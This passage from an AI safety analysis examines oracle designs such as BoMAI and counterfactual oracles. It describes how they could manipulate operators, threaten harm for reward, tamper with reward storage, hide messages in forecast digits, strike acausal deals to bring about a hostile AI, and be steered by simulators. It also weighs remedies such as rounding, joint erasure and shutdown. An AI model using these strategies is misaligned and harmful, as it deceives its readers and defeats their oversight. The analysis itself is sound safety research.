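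Users can mark down a system for misleading them only if they notice, and participants in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were poor at telling when their partner made things up. If that is typical, rewarding a system for user approval gives it little reason to avoid false claims. Teaching a model to resist pressure from users is only a partial remedy, because the model also needs to change its answer when a user supplies good evidence.

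*Goals Without Authors*, by the AI safety organisation LawZero, attributes sycophancy to how developers build language models. LawZero proposes a system whose core learns to estimate whether statements are true, rather than to please people. This would remove the reward for approval, but training would still need a source of correct answers. Developers can check a predicted share price against the actual price, but they may have nothing except human judgement to check a philosophical argument or a research plan against.

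### A boxed agent with a human grader

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) let a person give the reward and try to remove the system's incentive to affect anything else. Their design, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The system writes text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the system gets zero reward for any remaining steps.

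BoMAI maximizes only its reward in the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving the room, and by then the episode's rewards are final. Power outside the room therefore can't increase the reward it maximizes, even if BoMAI can work out how to get that power.

The counterfactual oracle also relies on an episode that ends in time, but its readers see the answer only after it has lost any chance of a reward, whereas BoMAI's reader decides the reward. Cohen and colleagues would use an automatic grader for simple tasks. They include the operator so that the system can also handle tasks that only a person can judge, such as constructing a good argument, and not as a safety measure. Having the operator decide the reward gives BoMAI an incentive to be convincing, and to be correct only as far as the operator can recognise correctness. If a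 flawed proof would convince the operator 90% of the time and a sound one 80% of the time, BoMAI does better with the flawed proof.

Cohen and colleagues don't regard such deception as dangerous, because people can learn from it and try again. After finding a fault in one solution, a team could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its next proposal, and so become better judges. This works when people discover the fault before it does serious harm. An operator who leaves with a convincing but wrong design for a medicine may find out too late. BoMAI would not have aimed at the harm, but it would have steered the operator by choosing the design for its effect on them.

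BoMAI might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues call this concern more serious, but doubt that it is extremely dangerous. The system can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. They add that threatening a catastrophe is probably not its most credible option. Still, an operator who went into the room to get an answer and use it would find it hard to do nothing.

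Even with an honest operator, BoMAI faces the same problem as the automatic grader, because a computer has to store the reward. BoMAI learns how the world works from experience, which may fit two explanations of its reward equally well. The reward could be the number that the operator types, or it could be the number in a certain memory cell. If BoMAI adopts the second explanation, it might trick the operator into starting a process, after leaving the room, that alters the cell. A causal diagram in which the outside world cannot affect the reward doesn't rule this out, because the system acts on its own model of the world. Cohen and colleagues conclude more generally that good properties in such a diagram do not guarantee good behaviour.

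The proposed remedy is to make the system favour explanations that need little memory. An explanation that uses ℓ units of memory during an episode starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, for example, ten extra units divide the weight by about 1,000. Keeping track of events outside the room during an episode should take extra memory, so explanations under which outside interference is worthwhile start with less weight.

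Cohen and colleagues assume that every sufficiently accurate explanation of this harmful kind needs more memory than the true one. As initial evidence, they found that successful game-playing and control programs used more memory in larger environments. Given the assumption, they prove that the probability of BoMAI eventually using only harmless explanations approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof doesn't cover the period before then, for which they offer informal arguments. The algorithm would also need far too much computation to run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version, reaches the same conclusion and again calls BoMAI impractical.

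Even a perfect version of this remedy would leave BoMAI with an incentive to influence the operator. The counterfactual oracle can use human judgement without creating that incentive if, as Dai allows, people write the label after seeing only the question. They can take as long as they like, and a machine can later compare their answer with the oracle's. But the oracle then gets the most reward by predicting what those people will write, including their mistakes.

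## Assumptions about the world model: other forecasters, copies and simulations

People may still have forecasts after one answer is erased, because they may have read another oracle's answer or an earlier answer from the same oracle. P2 requires that an erased answer not affect anything that determines the true value, so it matters what else people can read after an erasure. The oracle's beliefs about that situation also matter, because the oracle tries to predict the value the grader will record.

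### A second oracle asked the same question

Armstrong and O'Rourke express their warning about a second oracle in symbols. If people ask two oracles about the same quantity, F, the first oracle's best answer is 𝔼(F | E₁), but the people asking want 𝔼(F | E₁, E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the erasures of the first and second oracles.

Armstrong and O'Rourke had in mind people who turn to a second oracle after an erasure, but the problem also arises if people routinely consult both. Take the company with a base profit of 6 from their experiment, and suppose investors follow the average of whatever forecasts they can see. If they see none, the profit is 6. Otherwise it is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the average. Each oracle has its own random device. When the first device erases the forecast o₁, investors usually still see the second oracle's forecast, o₂, and vice versa. Each oracle therefore learns to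 predict the profit that the other's forecast produces:

o₁ = 4.2 + 0.6o₂

o₂ = 4.2 + 0.6o₁

The only solution is for both oracles to forecast 10.5, which is the self-confirming value. If both start at 6 and learn at the same pace, their forecasts rise to 7.8, then 8.88, then 9.53, closing 40% of the remaining gap each round.

This calculation leaves out the rare episodes in which both devices erase. If each device erases with probability ε, both forecasts settle at (4.2 + 1.8ε)/(0.4 + 0.6ε), which is 10.39 when ε is 1% and 9.52 when it is 10%.

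The oracles don't cooperate or aim at this result. Each honestly reports what will happen if investors don't see its own forecast. P2 holds within a single episode, because the erased forecast affects nothing. The influence comes through learning, since the second oracle's forecast reflects earlier episodes in which investors read the first oracle's forecasts.

If one random device hid both forecasts, each oracle would learn only from episodes in which investors saw neither forecast, and both would forecast 6. Separate devices would also work if each oracle were rewarded only when both forecasts were hidden. But if each device hid its forecast 1% of the time, only one question in 10,000 would provide a training episode.

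Either remedy requires the oracles' owners to cooperate, and they may be rivals. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its answer, but knows that people will see the other's. When there are many oracles, hiding one answer at a time makes little difference to what any of them predicts, because people still see the rest.

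When several forecasts are self-confirming, the oracles' starting forecasts can determine which one they reach. In the bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% were all correct once people had read them. If a higher forecast always makes a run more likely, two oracles that start below 60% will drift to 10%, and two that start above 60% will drift to 90%.

Hudson and Treutlein write that only self-confirming forecasts can be an equilibrium between such oracles. This is true in the company example but not in the intensive care example, where doctors give extra care only when the forecast risk of death is above 70%, and no forecast is self-confirming. Two oracles can still reach an equilibrium there by giving different forecasts, such as 90% and 20%. Each forecast is accurate when it is hidden, because the doctors then act on the other one. When the doctors see both, they act on the average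 of 55%, so they give no extra care and 90% of these patients die.

### Repeated and related questions

A single oracle can create the same loop. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to want an answer to every question, so operators will probably ask again after an erasure, perhaps in different words. Suppose people ask one oracle about the company twice, and the device treats the two answers separately. When it erases the first forecast, investors usually read the second. Because both forecasts come from the same oracle, the two equations become one, o = 4.2 + 0.6o, and the answer is again 10.5.

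A rule against asking the same question twice would not be enough, because the answer to one question can reveal the answer to another. If the company pays a fifth of its profit in tax, investors can work out from a published tax forecast of 1.2 that the oracle expects a profit of 6, even if the device has erased the profit forecast.

Operators could sort questions by subject and erase whole groups, but they would have to notice every connection that a clever reader might use. They would also have to deal with forecasts made at different times. If people ask every month about the company's profit for the year, erasing December's answer does not undo what investors did after reading the previous eleven. To get one clean training example, the operators would have to hide all twelve answers, and investors would go without a forecast for the year.

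### Choosing the imagined world

Erasure trains an oracle to predict a world in which people don't see its answer. Designers might prefer a different imagined world, and Hudson and Treutlein compare several.

An oracle can be designed to predict the world as it would be if that oracle did not exist, but this doesn't help much if there are other oracles like it. A single oracle of this kind forecasts a profit of 6 for the company. With two, each predicts a world in which the other would be alone and forecast 6, so each forecasts 7.8. Three oracles each forecast 8.88, and ten each forecast 10.45. Each additional oracle moves the forecasts closer to the self-confirming value.

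The regress can start even with one oracle. Being asked an important question is strong evidence that people want an oracle's answer, so if the oracle imagines a world without itself, it should expect the people there to build another oracle and ask that one. The replacement would reason the same way about its own absence, and so on.

Designers could stop the regress by having the oracle imagine a world in which nobody can build an oracle. Hudson and Treutlein regard this as necessary for preventing loops between counterfactual oracles, although shared erasures also work for the company, where the two oracles are the only forecasters. But a world without oracles may be too different from the real one. Hudson and Treutlein suggest that predictions about a world without AI could still contain useful AI safety research, but would be a poor guide to policies for delaying the deployment of advanced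 AI. It is also hard to say what the imagined world must exclude. Trading software makes forecasts that can come true because people act on them, and people cause asset bubbles without software. And designers cannot use a random device to move a question into such a world and see what happens.

The last option replaces the real oracle with a simple one that gives fixed answers. People in the imagined world still get a forecast, so they don't look for another. Suppose the simple oracle always repeats last year's profit, which was 5. The real oracle then predicts 4.2 + 3 = 7.2, stopping after one step of the loop. When investors read 7.2, the profit becomes 8.52, so the forecast is still wrong.

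The substitution has to cover every oracle. If each of two oracles imagines that only it is replaced, investors in each imagined world average the replacement forecast of 5 with the other oracle's forecast, and both oracles end up forecasting 8.14 instead of 7.2. Hudson and Treutlein also warn that the real oracle must not influence the choice of its replacement.

| Imagined world | Safety | Usefulness | Training |
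|---|---|---|---|
| People don't see the answer | Fails if they read related forecasts | Good if a missing answer is nothing unusual | Random erasures provide examples |
| The oracle doesn't exist | People may consult or build another | Similar, until people build a replacement | No direct examples |
| Nobody can build an oracle | Ends the regress | Poor for questions about a world with AI | No known method |
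| A simple oracle answers instead | Stops after one step if it replaces every oracle | Close to ordinary life, but still wrong once published | Perhaps by publishing the simple answer at random |

The last entry in the table extends erasure. When the device hid the oracle's answer, it could publish the simple answer instead, and the grader could then check the hidden answer against the result. Readers would have to treat the simple answer as they would the oracle's, which they might not do if it was noticeably worse. Overall, Hudson and Treutlein judge that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than some of those they have no idea how to implement.

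### Counterfactual and consequence-blind oracles

The choice of imagined world determines what an oracle predicts, but not why it chooses one prediction over another. An oracle is *consequence-blind* if it chooses its prediction without regard to any effect of making it. Hudson and Treutlein treat this property as separate from being counterfactual, and an oracle can have either without the other.

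| | Takes account of its prediction's effects | Consequence-blind |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the real world** | Steers towards predictable events | May reach a self-confirming forecast, but doesn't select it for a purpose |
| **Predicts an imagined world** | May steer people in the real world or in the imagined one | Has no reason to steer |

A counterfactual oracle that isn't consequence-blind might predict a world in which nobody reads its answer, yet skew the prediction because of what real readers will do with it. Similarly, a person whose friends ask whether Harry Potter would beat Superman in a fight knows that the fight is fictional, but may still choose her answer to impress them. If the imagined world instead has people who can respond to the prediction, the oracle might also try to influence them. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that predicting an imagined world makes an oracle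 safer only insofar as it makes the oracle consequence-blind.

The opposite combination is a consequence-blind oracle that predicts the real world. It may model the machine it runs on accurately without recognising that this machine produces its predictions. To predict the world, it must predict what the machine will say, which means predicting what the machine will predict about itself. If the oracle follows this chain far enough, it may end at a self-confirming forecast. Hudson and Treutlein think this could be safer than deliberate steering, because no objective selects the forecast, but they are worried because nobody knows which forecast will come out. Designers could stop the chain early by giving the oracle a fixed guess about the machine's output, which comes close to the simple-oracle option.

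Hudson and Treutlein generally describe a consequence-blind oracle as one that doesn't know that it exists in the real world or doesn't know that its prediction affects anything. The no-incentive argument doesn't require this ignorance, because P1 to P6 can hold for an oracle that knows all about its readers. Ignorance would add protection if P6 failed, because an oracle with a stray preference about its readers couldn't act on it without knowing that it had readers.

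### Oracles that don't recognise themselves

The imagined world can be part of an oracle's objective or part of its beliefs. In the first case, the oracle understands the real world but aims to predict a different one. In the second, it aims to predict the real world but wrongly believes that nobody will see its answer. Hudson and Treutlein prefer the second for safety, although they expect it to be much harder to build. Developers would have to find and remove everything the oracle knows about itself, or censor its training data so thoroughly that it could never work out that it exists. Even a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions" might be enough for it to work this out.

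*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes an oracle of this second kind. It would learn to predict text and other data, and its model of the world would give its own hardware no special status. If it read news stories about an AI project on a supercomputer in Mexico, it would learn about the project without concluding that the stories were about itself. To find a cure for cancer, people would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one in the next ten years, then carry out the treatment it describes.

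Byrnes sees a problem with the second question. Once the first cure has made the oracle famous, its most likely story about Alzheimer's disease may be that the scientists in Mexico learned the cure from their own oracle. The answer then depends on what the system predicts that oracle would output. He thinks the system is very unlikely to predict a manipulative oracle, but suggests asking for a scenario in which the discoverers have no access to an AI oracle.

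The main objection in the comments was that nobody knows how to build a system that lacks a concept of itself, or how to tell in advance whether a system will lack one. One commenter pointed out that a system often predicts events better if it knows that it affects them. The same commenter agreed that an oracle without a concept of itself, if it could be built, would probably be safe from the problems that come with pursuing goals. Byrnes had called the post preliminary, and he withdrew two of its examples, including a claim that any fixed computation without further input would be self-unaware.

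Even that is doubtful for self-confirming forecasts. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John Maxwell (2019) considers a version of Demski's fictional forecasting system that models itself the way it models any other object. He argues that it wouldn't make self-confirming forecasts by default, because it can't know what its prediction will be while it is still working it out. A stock analyst who worries that her column will move the market can look for a column that stays true after publication, but a simple predictor has no reason to take this extra step. Maxwell offered $100 to the first person who could clearly explain how such a system might still go wrong.

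The winner, a commenter called Bunthut, described a system with a crude belief about "the metal box on your desk", which is the system itself. It believes that the box makes whichever self-confirming forecast leads to the most paperclips. Suppose you ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how well you protect them, which depends on what the box tells you. The system works out which forecasts would be self-confirming and expects the box to give the lowest, because people who distrust digital records buy more paper and paperclips. It therefore reports that number as its own prediction, which turns out to be right. The system doesn't want paperclips or know that it is the box, but it makes its belief about the box true by acting on it.

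That belief is oddly specific, but a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (Maxwell, 2019), shows that a much more natural one is enough. Suppose the system has learned only that a certain predictor is always right. If its draft forecast has that predictor announcing a profit of 6 for the company, the system calculates that the announcement would lead to a profit of 7.8, which would make the predictor wrong. It revises the announcement to 7.8, finds that the profit would now be 8.88, and continues until the announcement and the profit agree at 10.5. The predictor could be the system itself or a rival. The result depends on the system trusting the predictor and revising its forecast until the parts are consistent.

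The same post describes how simulation could lead to a similar result. A system that tries to predict itself may simulate a copy of itself, which simulates another copy, until one of them runs out of computing power and gives no answer. The copy above the one that failed predicts a world with no forecast, the next predicts a world in which people read that prediction, and each level moves closer to a self-confirming forecast. Repeated use can have this effect even without simulation. If operators keep asking the same question and the system has access to its previous answer, its answer may change until it reaches one that stays correct. Two predictors that have no information about themselves can also have this effect on each other if each receives the other's predictions.

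Maxwell later conceded in the comments that the revisions in the first of these routes might not always converge. Changing the announcement to fit the result and changing the result to fit the announcement could work against each other. He still expected a good search method to favour self-confirming stories, because they are among the most plausible.

Learning can produce self-confirming forecasts even in a system that has no model of any predictor. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, gave a simple example in the comments on Maxwell's first post. In each round, a system predicts outcome A or outcome B. If it predicts A, then A happens 99% of the time. If it predicts B, then B always happens. The system assumes that its predictions have no effect, so it tries to learn one fixed probability and predicts each outcome as often as it expects to see it. If it predicts B in a fraction f of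 rounds, B happens in a fraction

f + 0.01(1 − f),

which is larger than f unless f is already 1. The system raises its estimate, predicts B more often, and sees B more often still. In the long run it predicts B every time. It ends up with the more predictable outcome without ever preferring predictability.

Kosoy's learner violates P1, because it learns from predictions that people have read. With erasures, the learner would see how often B happens when nobody reads a prediction, which would stop the drift. Loops that come from believing in another infallible predictor would remain, because people can go on reading that predictor's answers after an erasure. Maxwell suggests asking about a world in which people ignore all such predictors, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the same suggestion.

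A system that starts out ignorant of itself may not remain so, either. In the same comments, Evan Hubinger argued that machine learning favours simple models, and that a system that needs to predict its own behaviour would be simpler if it used the same machinery to make predictions and to model its own decision-making, instead of storing that information twice. He expects such a system to identify itself with the thing it is modelling. Maxwell replied that a system can be good at predicting its own outputs without recognising them as its own, just as a person may expect every stapler in an office to work the same way without concluding that they are all one stapler. They did not resolve the disagreement, and doing so would take evidence about trained systems.

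### Simulators who control the labels

An oracle that does understand its situation has to consider whether the episode is real. Somebody with enough computing power could simulate an oracle, ask it a question and grade the answer however they liked. If the oracle cannot distinguish a simulation from a real episode, it has to give one answer that scores well across both.

Suppose an oracle believes that an event has probability 0.7, but also gives a probability w to being in a simulation whose owner will record the event as having happened. With squared error as the score, its best report is

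0.7(1 − w) + w.

This is 0.703 if w is 1%, and 0.85 if w is 50%, so a small suspicion changes a numerical forecast only slightly. If the grade is all or nothing, the oracle's answer can change suddenly. Suppose the oracle must match an answer exactly, and its best honest answer has a 70% chance of being right. It does better by giving the simulator's preferred answer once w exceeds about 41%. If the question is hard and the best honest answer has only a 1% chance of matching, a w of 1% is enough.

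The simulator gains because the real oracle reasons the same way, and so gives people in the real world the answer that the simulator wanted them to read. Erasure doesn't prevent this, since the simulator can stage an episode that looks like any other and hide the answer from the simulated people. The oracle is only trying to match the label it will receive, as its designers intended, but it believes that the label may come from a source they never considered. It doesn't need to care about later episodes or the simulator's plans.

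### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

It is unclear how much weight an oracle should give to such possibilities. In 2016, Paul Christiano argued that the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, an idealized method of prediction, gives them a great deal. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) presents the argument in detail. The prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of data before any of it has arrived. Every program that could produce a sequence contributes to that sequence's probability, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of the program's length. To predict the next item, one keeps the programs that match the data so far and takes the weighted average of their predictions.

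Christiano's argument starts from the fact that a very short program can run an entire universe, if the universe has simple laws and the program has enough time. Some of these universes will produce intelligent life. The inhabitants may work out that their universe is simple enough to carry weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere may use that prior to make important decisions. They could then arrange for part of their universe to output the data those people are likely to see. Their program would gain weight by predicting correctly for a long time, then make a false prediction when doing so would serve their purposes.

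Such a program need not be longer than an honest one, even though it has to produce both the data and the plotters. An honest program that predicts the images from a particular camera must also describe a universe, and then specify where in that universe to find the camera. The plotters can leave out part of that description by concentrating on data that somebody will use for an important decision. If one data source in a quadrillion is that important, this shortens their program by about 50 bits and so multiplies its weight by about a quadrillion. Christiano's conclusion depends on whether this reduction is larger than the number of bits needed to describe how the plotters' output leaves their universe.

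People disagree about how much of their resources the inhabitants would need for this. The inhabitants cannot observe which part of their universe the program reads out, so they don't know where to put their message or whether anybody has received it. Christiano replies that they could identify the simplest places for a program to read from and send the message through many of them at once. This might take only a small part of their resources, but they would still be guessing which places the program reads.

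The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different problem in *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*. The plotters can't simulate people who use the universal prior, because calculating it would take unlimited computation. At best, they can simulate people who use some practical approximation. But practical methods favour programs that give answers quickly, so a program that must run a whole universe, including its irrelevant galaxies, before it predicts anything would be a poor candidate. The plotters therefore have little influence over the methods they can simulate, and they can't work out how to use their influence over the ideal prior.

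The plotters face a further difficulty if they simulate a world that contains a simulation of their own world. The inner copy always runs more slowly than the original, so by the time they see which of their actions somebody reads out, they will have taken that action long ago.

A commenter answered that the plotters don't need to simulate everything. One of ten experts advising a government can guess what will win its trust without simulating the government and the other advisers. The predictors people build are rarely the most efficient possible, which leaves room for a cleverer program inside them. Useful explanations can also be slow to compute, as theories in physics show. nostalgebraist replied that an approximation can differ from the ideal in the respect that matters, even when the error is tiny. Air flowing past a wing behaves very differently in a thin layer at the surface, and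 a model that leaves out this layer gets the forces wrong.

Cole Wyeth has become more sympathetic to the argument. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) points out that the universal prior ignores the fact that the predictor is a computer inside the universe it predicts. He thinks this mistake may make an attack possible, though he still has many reservations about the argument. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) goes further, arguing that the universal prior isn't essential and that a more general argument can replace Christiano's.

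If Matolcsi is right, objections to the mathematics of the universal prior don't settle the matter for an oracle, because a capable oracle could use ordinary reasoning to arrive at the idea that it might be in a simulation, as people have done. But it would then have no formula that gives the idea much weight. Current language models don't weigh up every possible program, and none of these arguments yields an estimate of w for a system that developers could build.

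Designers could lower w by asking questions that nobody would bother to simulate. A simulator has little to gain from an oracle that forecasts one company's profit. The danger is greatest for questions whose answers would shape the future, such as how to design a more powerful AI system, which are among the questions people most want an oracle to answer.

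## Deals with other oracles and with future AI systems

A counterfactual oracle is meant to be safe because it is indifferent to what happens when people read its answer. But this indifference also means it loses little or nothing by writing an answer that is terrible for its readers. It could therefore trade such an answer to another agent that would reward it in the episodes where its answer is erased. P5, the premise that the oracle weighs only the causal effects of its own answer, is meant to rule out such trades.

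An *acausal deal* is cooperation between agents that cannot communicate but can predict each other's choices. Stuart Armstrong described how two counterfactual oracles could make one at their readers' expense.

### Two oracles and two messages

Suppose two counterfactual oracles answer different questions, and each has its own random device. Each can give an honest answer, x, or an answer, y, that leads its readers to build a hostile AI. That AI takes control of what the other oracle is forecasting and makes y the other oracle's highest-scoring answer. It can do this without letting the other oracle out of its box.

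If each device erases 1% of answers, there are four cases:

| | People read the second answer | The second answer is erased |
|---|---|---|
| **People read the first answer** | 98.01%: neither oracle earns anything | 0.99%: only the second oracle earns a reward, and a y from the first helps it |
| **The first answer is erased** | 0.99%: only the first oracle earns a reward, and a y from the second helps it | 0.01%: both earn a reward, and honesty pays best |

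The first oracle cares only about the bottom row, and in 99% of those episodes people read the second oracle's answer. Each oracle can therefore help the other in episodes it doesn't care about itself. The people lose in every case except the last, because whenever anyone reads a y from either oracle, it leads to a hostile AI.

Let ε be the probability that the second oracle's answer is erased. Let G be the amount by which y outscores x for the first oracle when people have read a y from the second. Let L be the amount by which y falls short of x when there is no hostile AI. If the second oracle gives y, the first oracle's expected gain from switching from x to y, in an episode where its own answer is erased, is

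(1 − ε)G − εL.

So y is the best reply to y when (1 − ε)G exceeds εL. With ε = 0.01, G = 0.5 and L = 1, the net gain is 0.495 − 0.01 = 0.485.

If the second oracle gives x, nobody builds a hostile AI, and the first oracle simply loses L by giving y. The best reply to x is therefore x. To fill in the rewards, suppose that an honest answer always earns 1, and that y earns 1.5 if the other oracle's message has produced a hostile AI and 0 otherwise. The first oracle's expected reward is then:

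| First oracle's answer | Second oracle gives x | Second oracle gives y |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | 0 | 1.485 |

The game is a stag hunt, a coordination problem in which two hunters can catch a stag together but either can catch a hare alone. Both (x, x) and (y, y) are stable. The oracles do better at (y, y), but an oracle that gives y while the other gives x gets nothing. Armstrong's terms for x and y, "defection" and "cooperation", suggest a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, which isn't true here.

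An oracle that is unsure what the other will do should give y only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do the same. The threshold probability is L/((1 − ε)(G + L)), or about 67% with these numbers.

However, L might be far smaller than 1. Armstrong notes that an oracle could put its message in the least significant digits of a forecast. If the message changes a forecast by no more than 0.0001, it adds at most 0.00000001 to the squared error, and the threshold falls to about two in a hundred million. Honesty is still the best reply to honesty, but by so small a margin that the slightest suspicion about the other oracle is enough to make honesty the worse choice. Rounding is a simple defence, because a forecast limited to three digits carries about ten bits, far too few to encode the design of an AI system.

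Erasing more answers also helps when an oracle loses a lot by giving y. With G = 0.5 and L = 1, y stops being the best reply to y once the devices erase more than a third of answers. If an oracle loses almost nothing by giving y, the devices would have to erase almost all answers.

### Why causal reasoning is not enough

Two similar oracles that follow functional decision theory treat their two choices as a single choice. They compare 1 if both give x with 1.485 if both give y, so both give y. An oracle that follows causal decision theory takes the other's choice as given, so it has no reason to give y as long as it expects the other to give x. Building oracles that follow causal decision theory therefore looks like a solution.

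Armstrong objects that developers can choose the decision theory of their own oracle but not of everyone else's. Suppose the first oracle reasons causally, the second follows functional decision theory, and each knows the other's code. The second oracle doesn't have to commit itself to y in advance. It only has to be the kind of system that gives y whatever the first one does, and it gains by being easy to predict. The first oracle works this out from the code and, still reasoning causally, gives y too because y is now its best reply. The causal oracle cannot make a matching commitment to refuse.

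The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, suggests that AIs might make such commitments credible by deploying subagents bound to instructions that others can audit. They might also agree to cooperate only with agents that have made the same commitment. The Center thinks such commitments could make conflict worse if several parties lock in incompatible demands, but could also create new opportunities for cooperation, which is the danger to readers when the parties are two oracles.

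Armstrong lists a group of causal counterfactual oracles as apparently safe, since they won't trade with one another. That is right if each oracle expects the others to be honest. But (y, y) is also an equilibrium for causal oracles. Although causal reasoning removes one route to this bad equilibrium, if each oracle somehow came to expect y from the others, none would have a reason to stop giving y itself.

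An oracle can also make this kind of deal with itself across episodes. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021) gives the example of a button that gives an agent a reward of 1 in the present episode and −10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the present episode should press it. But suppose the agent reasons that its predecessor faced the same choice and decided in the same way. If it presses, its predecessor probably did too, and its total for the present episode is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, the total is 0, so it refrains as if it cared about the future, even though P4 holds. Hudson and Treutlein apply this to oracles. An acausal oracle might accept a worse score on one prediction because doing so is evidence that it will also choose its other predictions to help one another. They think this is especially likely if people ask it more questions before the first one resolves.

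Even a causal oracle may reason in this way if it doesn't know which oracle it is. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 1 if both cooperate and loses 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Normally, defecting against a cooperator raises a player's payoff from 1 to 2. But if there is a 50% chance that the players' moves are swapped, a lone defection gives each player only 0.5 on average, so a selfish causal player does better by cooperating with a cooperator. An oracle that might be any of several copies has a similar reason to choose the policy that is best for all of them.

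Two oracles cannot help each other if the same random device hides both their answers, as in the remedy for loops between forecasters, because each earns a reward only when nobody has read either answer. But this prevents deals only if each oracle also *believes* that there are no other oracles outside the arrangement. An oracle that suspects there are others could describe an AI that would search for them and reward those that would have done the same for it.

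LessWrong user cousin_it pointed out that an oracle might be more prone to such deals the less it knows. An oracle that is asked about tomorrow's weather and suspects that other oracles exist might answer with an argument that persuades people to reward every oracle that gives such an argument. Armstrong adds that this is fairly unlikely to succeed at first, because the message would have to take effect in time and coincide with an erasure elsewhere.

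### A future AI that pays for its own arrival

cousin_it also proposed a deal that needs no second oracle at the start. Suppose an oracle has to forecast a quantity two days ahead, and a hostile AI is going to take over the world tomorrow, whatever the oracle says. The AI will then control the quantity, so it can make the forecast come true or simply give the oracle full marks. In return, it wants the oracle's answer to contain a message that would lead readers to build a hostile AI sooner.

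The oracle needs only causal reasoning to accept the deal, because its answer causes the reward in the ordinary way. After an erasure, the AI can look up the stored answer, or rerun the oracle's program to find out what it was, and then set the quantity accordingly. The oracle therefore has an incentive to write the message even if P5 holds perfectly. Premise P2 fails because an erased answer now affects the true value.

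The future AI has to do the unusual reasoning. When it rewards the oracle, the answer has been erased, so nobody read the message and the AI gained nothing from it. The AI benefits only in the other world, where the random device did not erase the answer. This resembles a thought experiment called the *counterfactual mugging*. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 to anyone who would have handed over the $100 on tails. People disposed to pay gain $4,950 on average. Once the coin has landed tails, however, paying only costs them $100, so a causal reasoner refuses.

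As Wei Dai noted, the chain works only if the future AI would keep its side of the deal in that situation. With a 1% erasure rate, the AI has to do so in 1% of cases and arrives early in the other 99%, so the deal benefits it on average even if arriving early is worth only slightly more than a hundredth of what it gives up.

The effect can then extend to earlier days. Suppose an oracle answers a new question every day, each question resolves two days later, and readers of a harmful message need half a day to build an AI and let it take control. If every answer were honest, a hostile AI would appear on day 100.

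- The answer given on day 99 resolves on day 101, after the AI has taken over. The oracle therefore has a reason to include the message. If people read it, a hostile AI appears halfway through day 99.
- The answer given on day 98 resolves on day 100. The AI that people would build after reading the next day's answer now arrives in time to reward this one, so the oracle has a reason to include the message here too.
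- The same reasoning applies to day 97, day 96 and so on, back to day 1.

Each link in the chain holds only if h > g + b, where h is the time until an answer resolves, g is the gap between one answer and the next, and b is the time it takes to build the AI and for it to gain control. In the example, h is 2 days and g + b is 1.5 days, so the condition is met. If building the AI took a day and a half, the chain would not get past day 99. An AI that arrives after an answer has resolved is no use to the oracle, so a message that only makes a hostile AI possible eventually is not enough.

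The chain can only make a hostile AI arrive earlier, because it can't start unless someone would have built one even if all the oracles were honest. Two oracles with separate erasures can be more dangerous, because in the x and y game they produce the AI themselves.

cousin_it saw a particular danger in relying on oracles to build a safe AI. Without their help, a hostile AI becomes more likely, and the world without their help is the one that erased answers are about. A friendly AI might also reward oracles for hastening its arrival, with much less harmful results. But if only the hostile ones were willing to make such bargains, the chain would favour them.

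### Cutting the chain

Designers could use joint erasure, rewarding an oracle only when an erasure has hidden both its own answer and every other oracle's answer due to be published before its question resolves. In those cases, no later message could cause an AI to appear within the oracle's horizon, the period its forecast covers. But it would be difficult to identify all the other oracles, including those of rivals.

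Participants in the discussion suggested a practical version, in which operators stop using oracles after each erasure until the erased question resolves. They could compensate their clients through a kind of insurance, since erasures are rare. The idle time depends on how long questions take to resolve. An operator who asks one question a day, with a 1% erasure rate, would be idle about 23% of the time if questions took 30 days to resolve and 78% of the time if they took a year. All operators would also have to pause together. With a hundred such operators, at least one erasure would happen on 63% of the days when they were all working, so they would spend nearly all their time waiting. Joint erasure also removes only the later links, so an oracle whose horizon already includes the original hostile AI can still make a deal with it directly.

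One remedy is to ask only questions that resolve soon. If they resolved within minutes, the hostile AI would have to appear, take over the world and reward the oracle in that time. Armstrong suggests allowing longer answers to questions that resolve sooner. Limiting the time is probably the most dependable remedy, because it relies on how long those steps take and not on anyone's reasoning. But it excludes most of the questions people would want an oracle for, such as next year's profits or the result of a medical trial.

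One break, meaning a date that no question's horizon crosses, is enough to protect the answers given before it. If everyone agrees that no question asked before day 50 will resolve after it, nothing that happens later can reward the earlier answers. They are safe unless a hostile AI appears before day 50. The break barely restricts two-day questions, but it rules out one-year questions for the year before it. cousin_it objected that this takes worldwide coordination and protects only the answers given before the break. It also works only if the oracle expects people to keep the agreement, and they will be tempted to bend it to get longer forecasts.

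Armstrong's last remedy, discounting with shutdown, spreads the reward over time. Suppose the oracle forecasts a quantity for every day of the coming year and, after an erasure, earns a stream of reward that halves in value each month. The reward becomes final only at the end of the year, and the oracle forfeits all of it if people shut it down before then, which they do if a hostile takeover seems imminent.

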